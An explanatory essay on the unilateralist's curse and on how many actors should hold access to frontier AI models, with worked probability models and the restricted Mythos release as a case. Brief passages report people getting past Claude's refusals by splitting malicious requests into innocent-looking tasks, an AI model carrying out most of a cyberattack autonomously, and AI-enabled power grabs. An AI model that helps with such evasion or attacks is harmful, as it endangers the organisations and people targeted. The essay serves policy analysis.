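# The unilateralist's curse and how many actors should hold frontier AI access

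## Why does the number of actors with frontier AI access matter?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Whoever trains one must decide who else may use it. This decision involves safety as well as the usual questions of price and timing once the model can do serious damage in the wrong hands or give the people who control it a large advantage over everyone else.

Suppose a developer has a finished but unreleased model that can find unnoticed flaws in an operating system's code and write working attacks on them. The developer could keep the model for its own staff, sell it to everyone, or lend it to ten organisations, perhaps the firms that maintain the most widely used software, so that they can repair their products before anyone attacks them. Something similar happened in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partners such a model, Claude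 Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

The case for few holders is that each one adds a chance of misuse, and a single misuse can do great harm. A holder is a person or organisation able to direct the model's dangerous capabilities, and misuse is any seriously harmful use of them, whatever the motive. Someone at one of the ten firms might sell an attack to criminals. Someone else might be careless with a password. A third person might publish a flaw before a repair exists, sincerely believing that publicity will make the vendor act faster. Mistakes like the third become more likely as the number of holders grows, even if all of them mean well, because the most optimistic one decides for the rest. Philosophers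 call this the unilateralist's curse. The other nine firms cannot undo the harm, however careful they are. Anthropic estimates that, for most of its partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

The case for many holders starts with the developer, which is also a holder. If it keeps the model to itself, it has exclusive access to a capability that nobody outside can match. It could break into the systems of a rival, a bank or a ministry, and none of them would have an equally good tool for finding the security holes first. The worst outcome is a power grab, an attempt by a person or small group to gain control that existing checks can no longer remove. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes one route. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability, and the police and the army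 might then depend on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI. Other holders of comparable models could detect a power grab, defend against it or refuse to go along.

People who accept one of these arguments often accept the other. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski grants that advanced systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but still objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier. Cotra notes that keeping several companies level tightens the race and leaves less slack for safety work.

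If a developer doesn't release a model, one actor still has it and may be using it heavily. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in internal use before release. A company whose model can do the work of engineers has reason to use it internally instead of selling access to competitors. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

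Giving ten organisations access to the model gives defenders a head start, but it also lets the developer choose the ten. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum essay, welcomes Anthropic's restricted release as a precedent for that head start, but objects that it lets a few private actors decide who can prepare for threats on the scale of those a state could pose. OpenAI built a policy on this objection. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company called it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and offered a more permissive model to defenders who verify their identity.

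There are both financial and safety arguments for selling frontier models to everyone. According to an entry that Willison (2026) posted in June, developers recoup much of the cost of training in the few months when a model is both new and widely available. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and react to the technology. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June it lacked safeguards strong and precise enough to give them all access. By November it was selling one underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while vetted organisations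 can apply for Mythos. Whether the underlying model has a few holders or millions depends on whether using it with Fable's safeguards counts as holding it.

### What holding access can mean

People use "access" to mean at least five different arrangements, which differ in what the developer can see and what it can take back.

| Type of access | Can the developer monitor it? | Can the developer withdraw it? |
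|---|---|---|
| Possession of the weights | No | No |
| Unrestricted internal use | Yes, but it is watching itself | Yes, but no outsider can |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Yes, both the training data and the use | Yes, though the user keeps what it learned |
| Supervised use through the developer's servers | Yes, as far as it keeps records | Yes, for future requests only |
| Inspection without use | Yes | Yes, though the inspector keeps what it learned |

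The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured access* that sharing the weights is very different from lending out the model, because the donor cannot later reverse the decision and the recipient can pass the file on. A recipient can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Attempts to limit misuse by withholding part of a model tend to fail. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive, but users could find substitutes online. Giving the weights to ten firms is closer than it may seem to releasing an open-weight model, which anybody can download, because each firm can pass the file on. An actor that holds the weights therefore adds more to the risk of misuse than one with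 any other kind of access. It is also the hardest for a would-be usurper to disarm, since nobody can switch off its copy remotely.

The developer's own staff may have unrestricted internal use of the model. A report summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes access ranging from the whole company to select teams or executives, and warns that AI systems may themselves become users of other AI systems. The developer can log all this use and lock out an employee, but a senior leader who might misuse the model may also decide what the logs record and who reads them.

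Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own data. When it happens on the developer's servers, the developer keeps the weights and can examine the data and delete the result. Fine-tuning still gives deeper access than prompting. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends it to safety testers because it draws out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting misses. A customer with bad intentions could want it for the same reason. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model does so out of the developer's sight, and belongs in the first row of the table.

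Most users have supervised use, meaning they send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can refuse requests, spot patterns of misuse and close accounts. How well this works depends on the records the developer keeps. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of at least 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models, on the ground that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Some business customers are exempt, and *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that enterprise customers can now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Automatic filters still run on the exempt traffic. OpenAI may similarly see less of who is asking and why when customers reach its models through another company's platform. Closing an account also does not stop an attack the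 model has already written from working.

Outside evaluators can inspect a model, or the documents and logs about it, without putting it to work. In principle, this adds almost nothing to the risk of misuse and provides some check on power, because it is harder to keep secrets from outsiders who can inspect the model. In practice, inspecting a model is hard to separate from using it. Evaluators often want a version without the trained refusals, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Very deep access to a model's internal workings might even let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the weights. Accounts that expire, audit trails and on-site work reduce these dangers. More often, the problem is that evaluators get too little access. A European code of practice for AI developers calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations,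 but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

### Three numbers that go by one name

"How many actors have frontier AI?" has at least three answers, which differ by orders of magnitude.

The smallest group is the developers able to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tracks the computing power of the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The list leaves out smaller developers and all the Chinese ones, so the total is at least five. There may be fewer at the very front. Cotra puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another over the past couple of years.

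Another count is the number of organisations allowed to use a given model, which for Mythos Preview was about 50 and later about 200. OpenAI's April programme was meant to admit hundreds of teams and thousands of verified individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them.

The number of actors also depends on how many people inside each organisation can use the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes the safeguards for approved security work, takes one application per organisation. It allows up to 75 people on teams that attack systems with the owner's permission and up to 25 on teams that test systems such as power grids. Its lowest tier has no default limit. If 200 organisations each filled 75 seats, 15,000 people would have access. This figure is only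 an illustration, since the limits were not written for the original Mythos partners. Within its limit, each organisation largely decides who gets access. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on hosted models, lists permissions that customers of Google and OpenAI can set by role or by project.

The number that matters depends on the danger. For theft or an employee with a grudge, it is the number of people with access, and ten organisations may include several hundred people through whom something could go wrong. For a well-meant mistake such as premature publication, it is closer to the number of people with authority to publish. For a power grab, more people with access can mean less risk, because a plot inside a company where thousands of staff use the best model has more potential witnesses than one where only five executives do.

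Protection against a power grab from outside the company depends on the number of independent holders, meaning holders who do not act in concert and whose errors, motives and decisions do not share a common cause. Two hundred organisations renting one model from one developer count as far fewer than two hundred independent holders if the developer can cut them all off in an afternoon.

People disagree about how concentrated AI is. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a forum post, separates three meanings of the word. Development is concentrated when a few actors produce the leading models. Service provision is concentrated when a few companies run the models for everyone else. Control is concentrated when a few people decide what the models do. The post treats the three as independent. For example, five companies might build all the models while millions of customers direct them.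 On that view, AI can be concentrated in one sense and dispersed in another, so people who describe it differently can both be right.

A commenter objected that AI development, provision and use form a chain, so whoever dominates development or provision can cut off everyone else. The commenter expected this to happen during a period of very rapid AI progress. The post's author replied that Amazon could in theory seize the servers it rents out, but lets customers run what they like because it depends on their payments. Contracts and law could protect a customer's use of AI much as they protect a bank deposit.

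The threat of losing customers seems to restrain AI companies in ordinary times. It is weakest in the situation that worries people most, when a company is close to a decisive lead and may gain more from using its model than from renting it out. Shevlane noted in 2022 that governments or other bodies could regulate access, so the company hosting a model need not be the one that decides who uses it. But a government can also cut off access. After the United States barred foreign users from Fable and Mythos in 2026, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* concluded that countries relying on American models risk losing them whenever Washington chooses, and that some may turn to Chinese models instead.

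## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a well-meaning group to act more often than it should when any one member can act alone. For example, if ten firms know about a flaw, any one of them can publish it before a repair exists. The name comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

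One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. With so many people able to do it, someone was likely to do it eventually, even if nobody was malicious or unusually foolish.

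### The model

Let V* be the true value of an act to everyone it affects, whoever carries it out. V* is positive if the act is good and negative if it is bad. Any of n agents could carry out the act, but none of them knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and average zero. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

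F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the act is harmful, an agent mistakes it for a good one only when the error is larger than −V*, the amount needed to lift the estimate above zero. This happens with probability e = 1 − F(−V*). Each agent holds back with probability 1 − e, so all n agents hold back with probability (1 − e)^n. The probability that at least one acts is therefore 1 − (1 − e)^n.

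For their calculations, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. If an act's true value is −1, which is about as far below zero as a typical error is large, a single agent mistakes it for a good one 15.9% of the time.

| Number of agents | Chance that someone acts if V* = −1 | Chance that someone acts if V* = −2 |
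|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

The 2016 paper puts the probability past 50% at four agents. The exact figure falls just short, though nothing hangs on the difference.

Each extra agent adds less to the risk than the one before, because someone else is more likely to have acted already. For an act worth −1, the second agent adds 13 percentage points and the fifth adds 8. For the worse act, the risk is still climbing steeply when the group is large. Larger groups therefore make worse mistakes as well as more of them. Expected loss, which is each act's harm multiplied by its probability, is greatest for acts worth about −1 when there are five agents and about −2 when there are 100.

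An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that the risk approaches certainty as n grows, unless the largest possible error is too small to make the act look worthwhile. For example, if members never overestimate an act's value by more than 2, no group of any size would carry out an act worth −3.

A good act is more likely to be done when more agents can do it. A single agent would pass up an act worth +1 in 15.9% of cases, but five agents would all pass it up only about once in 10,000. The model therefore gives a reason to prefer few agents when bad opportunities are common, or when they do far more harm than the good ones bring benefit, but not in general.

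Economists had found the same pattern in auctions, where they call it the winner's curse. If five companies bid for an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, the highest bidder has probably overestimated its value and tends to overpay. With the errors assumed above, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87. Unlike a bidder, which seeks its own profit and loses its own money, the unilateralist is trying to help everyone, and everyone shares the loss.

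Bostrom and colleagues also describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as their number grows, while the highest estimate becomes less reliable. For an act worth −1, a majority of five agents is wrong 3.1% of the time, but at least one of the five is wrong 57.8% of the time. Only the decision rule differs between the two cases.

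### Where the assumptions strain

The assumption most likely to fail is that agents' errors are independent. Ten security firms read the same research and hire from the same places, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If five agents always made identical errors, they would behave like one agent, and the risk for an act worth −1 would stay at 15.9%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two agents' errors, the risk is about 41%. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken voting as a remedy, since the majority may have made the shared mistake.

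Other departures from the model make the problem worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, points out that real agents differ in reliability and appetite for risk. An agent who acts alone is more likely than the others to be error-prone or reckless, and an error-prone agent may also carry out the act badly. People also tend to overrate their own ideas.

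The post gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a tricky question correctly 90% of the time. The chance that none of them gets it wrong is about 35%. If outside and internal critics cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. Reducing the group to three organisations instead would raise it to 73%. Making organisations more careful can therefore work about as well as having fewer of them, at least where the danger is honest error. Malicious and careless holders need separate treatment, because better judgement about the common good does not prevent theft.

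### When one refusal is enough

The curse also runs in reverse when an act needs everyone's cooperation. Any one agent can then block the act, so the most pessimistic agent decides. Bostrom and colleagues call this unilateral spoiling. Their main example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If the members judged resolutions with the errors assumed above and voted for the common good, at least one of them would veto a resolution worth +1 in 57.8% of cases. Real vetoes often reflect national interest, but the United States at least appealed to the common good when it defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

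A rule that everyone must consent therefore replaces one bias with its opposite. Such a rule may work well when the act is irreversible and waiting does little harm, but it works badly when delay is harmful, as it might be if ten firms had to agree before any of them could warn the public about an attack already under way. An intermediate rule could require at least two of the post's ten organisations to act together. This would cut the chance of a mistaken act from 65% to 26%, removing much of the problem without giving any organisation a veto.

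### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, someone who wants to serve the common good and could take or block an action alone should become less willing to do either, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to comply: deliberating with the others, adjusting one's own judgement, and deferring to the group.

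Deliberation means sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If five agents pooled their estimates and went by the average, they would carry out an act worth −1 only 1.3% of the time. But the agents may not know who the others are, and people who have seen the same evidence still disagree. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act, as when a firm reveals a flaw to nine others by asking them whether to publish it.

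An agent who can't consult anyone can still adjust her own judgement. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, so she should ask how good the act would look if everyone else had considered it and held back. Sensible bidders in auctions similarly bid what the object would probably be worth if theirs were the highest bid, which is less than their first estimate.

In the model, this means raising the threshold for action from zero to some value T. Suppose that V* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so good and bad acts are equally common. The chance that at least one of n estimates exceeds T is 1 − F(T − V*)^n. The best T maximizes the average of V* multiplied by this chance. It is zero for one agent, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Four agents who use the best T carry out an act worth −1 in 8.8% of cases, compared with 49.9% if their threshold were zero.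 However, they miss an act worth +1 in 6.3% of cases, while four agents with a threshold of zero would almost never miss it.

These thresholds assume that everyone knows how many agents there are and how large their errors tend to be, and that everyone uses the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation. Even agents who can do it are still in a poor position, as the forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows. In its example, several scientists must each decide whether to write a paper that may be dangerous, and each has a favourable or unfavourable private impression. If the others all follow their impressions, a scientist's decision matters only when all the others had unfavourable ones, so she should stay silent too. But if everyone reasons this way and stays silent, she can infer nothing from the others' silence and might as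 well follow her own impression.

Actors can escape the loop by acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. In the post's example, fifteen scientists each have an impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper appears 98.7% of the time. If the paper is as likely to be good as bad, then at the equilibrium each scientist writes it with a probability of about 15% after a favourable impression. A harmful paper then appears about 43% of the time, and a good one goes unwritten about 18% of the time.

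That averages to an error rate of 30%, which is worse than the 25% they would get by letting one randomly chosen scientist decide. A majority vote would go wrong less than 2% of the time. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) proved that when identical agents who cannot communicate adopt their best shared strategy, none of them can improve the result by departing from it. He added that the agents could plausibly do better if they had different roles.

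Agents can reduce the risk from the unilateralist's curse by deferring to the group. An agent who defers may still believe that the act is a good idea, but doesn't do it. Bostrom and colleagues offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule works, such as letting the tallest person decide, because it reduces the risk to that of a single agent, however large the group. A majority vote does better, and agents who cannot hold one can try to imagine how it would go.

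Existing laws and customs can serve the same purpose. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The halt held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. National laws help less with a global problem, because the outcome then depends on the most permissive country, as it otherwise would on the most optimistic agent.

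It isn't obvious who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act excludes anyone who never acquired the means because they thought the act harmful. For example, a developer that refused on principle to build a dangerous model would have no say over the use of such models, while its less scrupulous rivals would. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether an agent who intends to act regardless of the result should be allowed to vote.

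### Do people correct for it unaided?

If people already made these adjustments, the simple formula would overstate the danger. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in eight experiments with 1,518 participants, reported in *It Only Takes One*. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, or lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money. In one game, described in Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a reward is in either box A or box B. Each player gets a private hint with a stated chance of being right, and the group opens A unless at least one player insists on B.

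People insisted on the risky option too often. Many did so when it looked only slightly better on their own information, although others might have known more. Reluctance to be solely responsible for a bad outcome reduced this tendency when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, but it was usually too weak to cancel it. This suggests that e is not a fixed trait of the agents. It may be lower in a group of five, whose members feel responsible for the decision, than in a group of five hundred.

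People make the same mistake in bargaining experiments. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reproduces results from a 1994 study by Holt and Sherman, in which people made offers for an object whose value the seller knew better than they did. When a naive buyer would offer too much, offers averaged 3.78, compared with a fully rational offer of 3.00. When a naive buyer would offer too little, they averaged 0.74, compared with 1.00. When the naive and rational offers were the same, they averaged 2.03, compared with 2.00. Buyers erred in both directions because they failed to think through what the seller's acceptance or refusal would tell them, not simply because they were reckless.

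Experienced bidders can do much better. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. Those firms bid repeatedly and with their own money, whereas someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery may face the choice once in a career, and a mistake would mostly harm other people. The experiments are probably a better guide to how that person would behave than the auctions are.

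### Has acting alone mostly been good?

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear the world would have been better off had everyone in history followed their principle. Much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. In the 2013 version, they conceded that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called embarrassing. They dropped Galileo from the 2016 version but kept Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and so revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read the documents presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them.

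They answer that Ellsberg could have imagined a different vote. Many outsiders, such as the American public, might have favoured publication. This makes his decision consistent with the principle but weakens the principle, since a determined unilateralist can usually think of an electorate that would agree with him. Outsiders also can't judge a secret they haven't seen. The 2013 version suggests imagining how they would vote if they knew it, so the unilateralist still has to guess the result.

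Bostrom and colleagues also reply more generally that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Or past societies may have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence, in which case removing the curse alone would have made things worse. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. If the outcomes of centuries of successful innovation were correlated, they were closer to a single bet on science than to thousands of separate bets, and one win is weak evidence that the odds were good.

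The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that this gives too little credit to acting alone. It lists people who did great good that way, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It also argues that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever, and comes from loyalty to friends and tribe, the punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. A general principle of conformity would add to that pressure. The essay accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that its dangers are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor part of them.

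The essay's examples are weaker evidence than they look. Schindler and Tubman defied people whose goals differed from theirs, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. One commenter made the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, did share their goal, but little harm would have followed if he had been wrong. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983, is remembered for holding back. None of them took a step that would have been catastrophic and irreversible had they been mistaken. The claim about weapons is also doubtful, since Lewis and colleagues open with a team of researchers who synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome when others might have refrained.

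Another objection, which appears only in the 2013 version, matters more for the concentration of power. The principle of conformity also helps to hold together groups that ought to fall apart. If several mafia bosses form a cartel that any of them could wreck by leaving, everyone else is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him. But the bosses may believe that they serve the common good, and a norm against acting alone would then keep the cartel going. Similarly, an employee who could expose an attempted power grab may hesitate because her colleagues all seem content.

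Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters in most of life, because institutions already correct for it and the optimist's decision is not final. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug by computer, along with a warning of possible side effects, should almost certainly pass it on, because years of trials will follow, many of them designed to catch such side effects. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, but society still gains from letting them try.

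Armstrong makes exceptions for tail risks, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. Tail risks are disasters so rare that institutions have had little practice with them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, whose defenders relied on safety reviews built for ordinary science. With so little data, people's estimates of such risks also vary more. In the model, if five agents consider an act worth −2, doubling the spread of their errors raises the chance from 10.9% to 57.8% that at least one of them carries it out. For weak regulation he cites leaded petrol, whose designer in the 1920s should have taken more care because no government of the time was equipped to catch the harm. Rules for a new technology usually arrive after it does, if at all.

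In 2016 Armstrong placed future AI, but not the AI of the time, in all three categories. How far his exceptions apply to a particular holder depends on whether anyone can still intervene after the holder makes a mistake. A developer can intervene when use is supervised, much as a drug trial can stop a bad drug, but not when the holder has the weights.

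## How much does each additional holder add to the risk of misuse?

The unilateralist's curse covers only some of the ways an extra holder can do harm. It applies to well-meant decisions, such as disclosing a flaw early. A developer might also publish a model's weights because it believes open research does more good than harm, or let AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) run unsupervised because it trusts its safeguards.

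Malice, carelessness and theft don't fit the unilateralist's curse. Someone who sells an attack to criminals has not overestimated its benefit to humanity, an employee who leaves a password in public code never weighed the common good, and a thief was never meant to be a holder. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) add indifference, where a company knows of a danger and goes ahead anyway. One of their examples is Ford, which discovered that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept building the car.

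Nobody knows how much each cause contributes to the risk of misuse, but suppose a holder's yearly chance of misuse is 0.5% from carelessness, 0.2% from malice, 0.2% from theft and 0.1% from well-meant mistakes, or about 1% in all. Eliminating the unilateralist's curse would remove only the well-meant mistakes, lowering the total to about 0.9%.

### The formula

Let p be the chance that one holder misuses the capability in a year, from any cause. A theft counts as a failure by the holder that let it happen. If all n holders have the same p and are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the formula for the curse with p in place of e.

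But e is a chance per decision and p is a chance per year, so the risk of misuse grows with time even if no one else gains access and no new decision arises. Over t years the exponent becomes nt.

| Holders | One year, p = 1% | Five years, p = 1% | One year, p = 0.1% | Five years, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.3% | 9.5% | 39.4% |

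Cutting each holder's chance of misuse to a tenth almost exactly offsets having ten times as many holders. Ten holders over five years carry the same risk as fifty holders over one year.

If each holder independently has probability p of misusing access, the nth holder adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the risk of misuse, because it makes a difference only if the other n − 1 have all avoided misuse. With p at 1%, the first holder adds 1 percentage point, the tenth adds 0.91 and the hundredth 0.37. The hundredth adds less only because at least one of the other ninety-nine has probably misused access already, so the smaller figure is not reassuring. If p is 0.01%, the hundredth holder adds 99% as much as the first.

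The claim that each additional holder adds less risk than the last also assumes that only the first misuse matters. That is reasonable for a harm so large that a second would add little. But most cyberattacks each have their own victims, so the relevant measure is the expected number of misuses. If each of n holders has probability p of misusing access, that number is np, and each new holder adds the full p however many there already are.

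### Some holders are riskier than others

A developer that limits access will normally admit the organisations it trusts most first. Suppose the first ten have a p of 0.1% each, the next ten 1%, and the last ten 5%. The total yearly risk is 1.0% with the first group, 10.5% with the second added, and 46.4% with all three. Each group adds several times as much risk as the one before, although the simple formula implies it should add less. Someone who extrapolated from a trouble-free first year with the most careful partners would badly underestimate the risk of expanding access.

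A holder's p also depends on how many of its people can use the model. If each person has a 0.01% chance of misusing it in a year, independently of the others, an organisation with 100 users has a p of about 1%. Ten organisations with 1,000 users each carry the same risk as a hundred organisations with 100 each. On these assumptions, limiting the number of users reduces risk as much as limiting the number of organisations. In practice, colleagues watch one another and some kinds of misuse take several people, so a large staff may be safer than this arithmetic suggests. Having more colleagues offers less protection against carelessness, because one lost password can be enough to let an outsider in.

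The risk of theft depends most on the weakest holder. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of success against each of nine holders and a 20% chance against the tenth. A thief who can make only one attempt will pick the tenth and succeed 20% of the time, while one who can try all ten will succeed 26.9% of the time. If the thief has only one attempt, adding the careless holder raises the risk from 1% to 20%, and adding another careful one leaves it unchanged. Grey and Segerie similarly argue that rival developers' weak security can undo the benefit of one company's strong security.

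The weakest point may be a company that is not on the list of holders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a release of Mythos Preview restricted to about 50 partners. That same day, a small group from a private Discord channel got into the model by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The access came through two companies whose security few people would have thought to consider. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg's reporting. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

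Criminals can also steal a customer's access without the customer knowing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole the keys that a victim's software used to reach an AI model. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

### When holders fail together

Holders who rent the same model rely on the same safeguards. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that someone finds a way round them, and that each holder then has a 20% chance of misusing the model. If the safeguards hold, nobody misuses it. Each holder's p is still 1% (5% × 20%), but the chance of at least one misuse is now 5% × (1 − 0.8^n), which is 4.5% for ten holders and about 5% for a hundred. It can never exceed the 5% chance that the safeguards fail.

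A hundred holders average one misuse a year whether they fail separately or together. When they fail together, nineteen years in twenty have no misuses and the twentieth has about twenty at once. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), writing in *Safety Cases* about AI systems that misbehave of their own accord, point out that simultaneous attempts may succeed before developers have time to respond. Police and security teams facing twenty attacks in a week would have the same trouble, which is a reason to worry more about holders failing together.

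Shared safeguards sometimes fail, and anyone who learns how to get around one can use the same method. One actor that Anthropic linked to Iran found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but refused less often when the actor broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. People using Claude to develop weapons software similarly split their work across sessions.

Splitting the hundred holders between two developers with separate safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing, raises the chance of at least one misuse from about 5% to nearly 10%. If each developer serves half of the holders, the split also makes a year with twenty simultaneous misuses much rarer. The independence that makes holders useful as a check on one another therefore also makes at least one misuse more likely.

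### What happens after a failed attempt

The formula assumes that one holder's attempt has no effect on the next. Clymer and colleagues call the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n, "naive" when applied to a developer that runs many AI systems. One of their objections is that developers may notice failed attempts and react. In their deliberately extreme example, a developer that catches one clear attempt at catastrophe withdraws all its systems until it has made a new case that they are safe. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

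If attempts are independent and continue until one succeeds or is caught, the probability that a success comes first is s / (s + c), where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is the chance that the developer catches it. Suppose 5% of attempts succeed, the developer catches 45%, and the other half fail unnoticed. The naive formula, which ignores detection, gives a 64% chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds. If the developer withdraws everyone's access after the first catch, the chance is 10%, however many more people are waiting to try.

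Clymer and colleagues add that even this calculation is too simple, because someone who fails unnoticed learns how the defences work and may do better next time. People also learn from one another. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign whose operators had Claude carry out most of the attack by itself. Anthropic reported that by September 2026 this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone could download tools that reproduce much of it.

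A developer can react in this way only if it can revoke access. It can't do that once other holders have the weights, so the formula's pessimistic estimate is more accurate in that case.

### Harm that would have happened anyway

An extra holder adds to the total risk only if the harm it causes would not have happened otherwise. Suppose there is already a 30% chance that somebody causes the same disaster this year with other tools. Ten new holders, each with a 1% chance of causing it, raise the total to 36.7%. They add 6.7 percentage points, compared with 9.6 if there were no other route. An attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from a second one, so the added risk depends on how far the new model is ahead of what is freely available.

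New holders can also lower the risk from everyone else. If ten holders each have a 1% chance per year of doing serious damage, the total yearly risk is 9.6%. If ten more join, and together they repair enough software to halve everyone's chance, the risk with twenty holders is 9.5%. The benefit depends on who the new holders are and on whether repairs reach users before attackers find the same flaws. It is also much more likely in software than in biology, where defenders can't protect a population by issuing a patch.

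### What is known about p

Nobody has measured p for catastrophic misuse. Researchers can estimate an accident rate for pathogen laboratories from their accident records, but frontier models have no comparable record of disasters. The existing evidence either covers smaller harms or single steps toward a large one, or consists of expert opinion.

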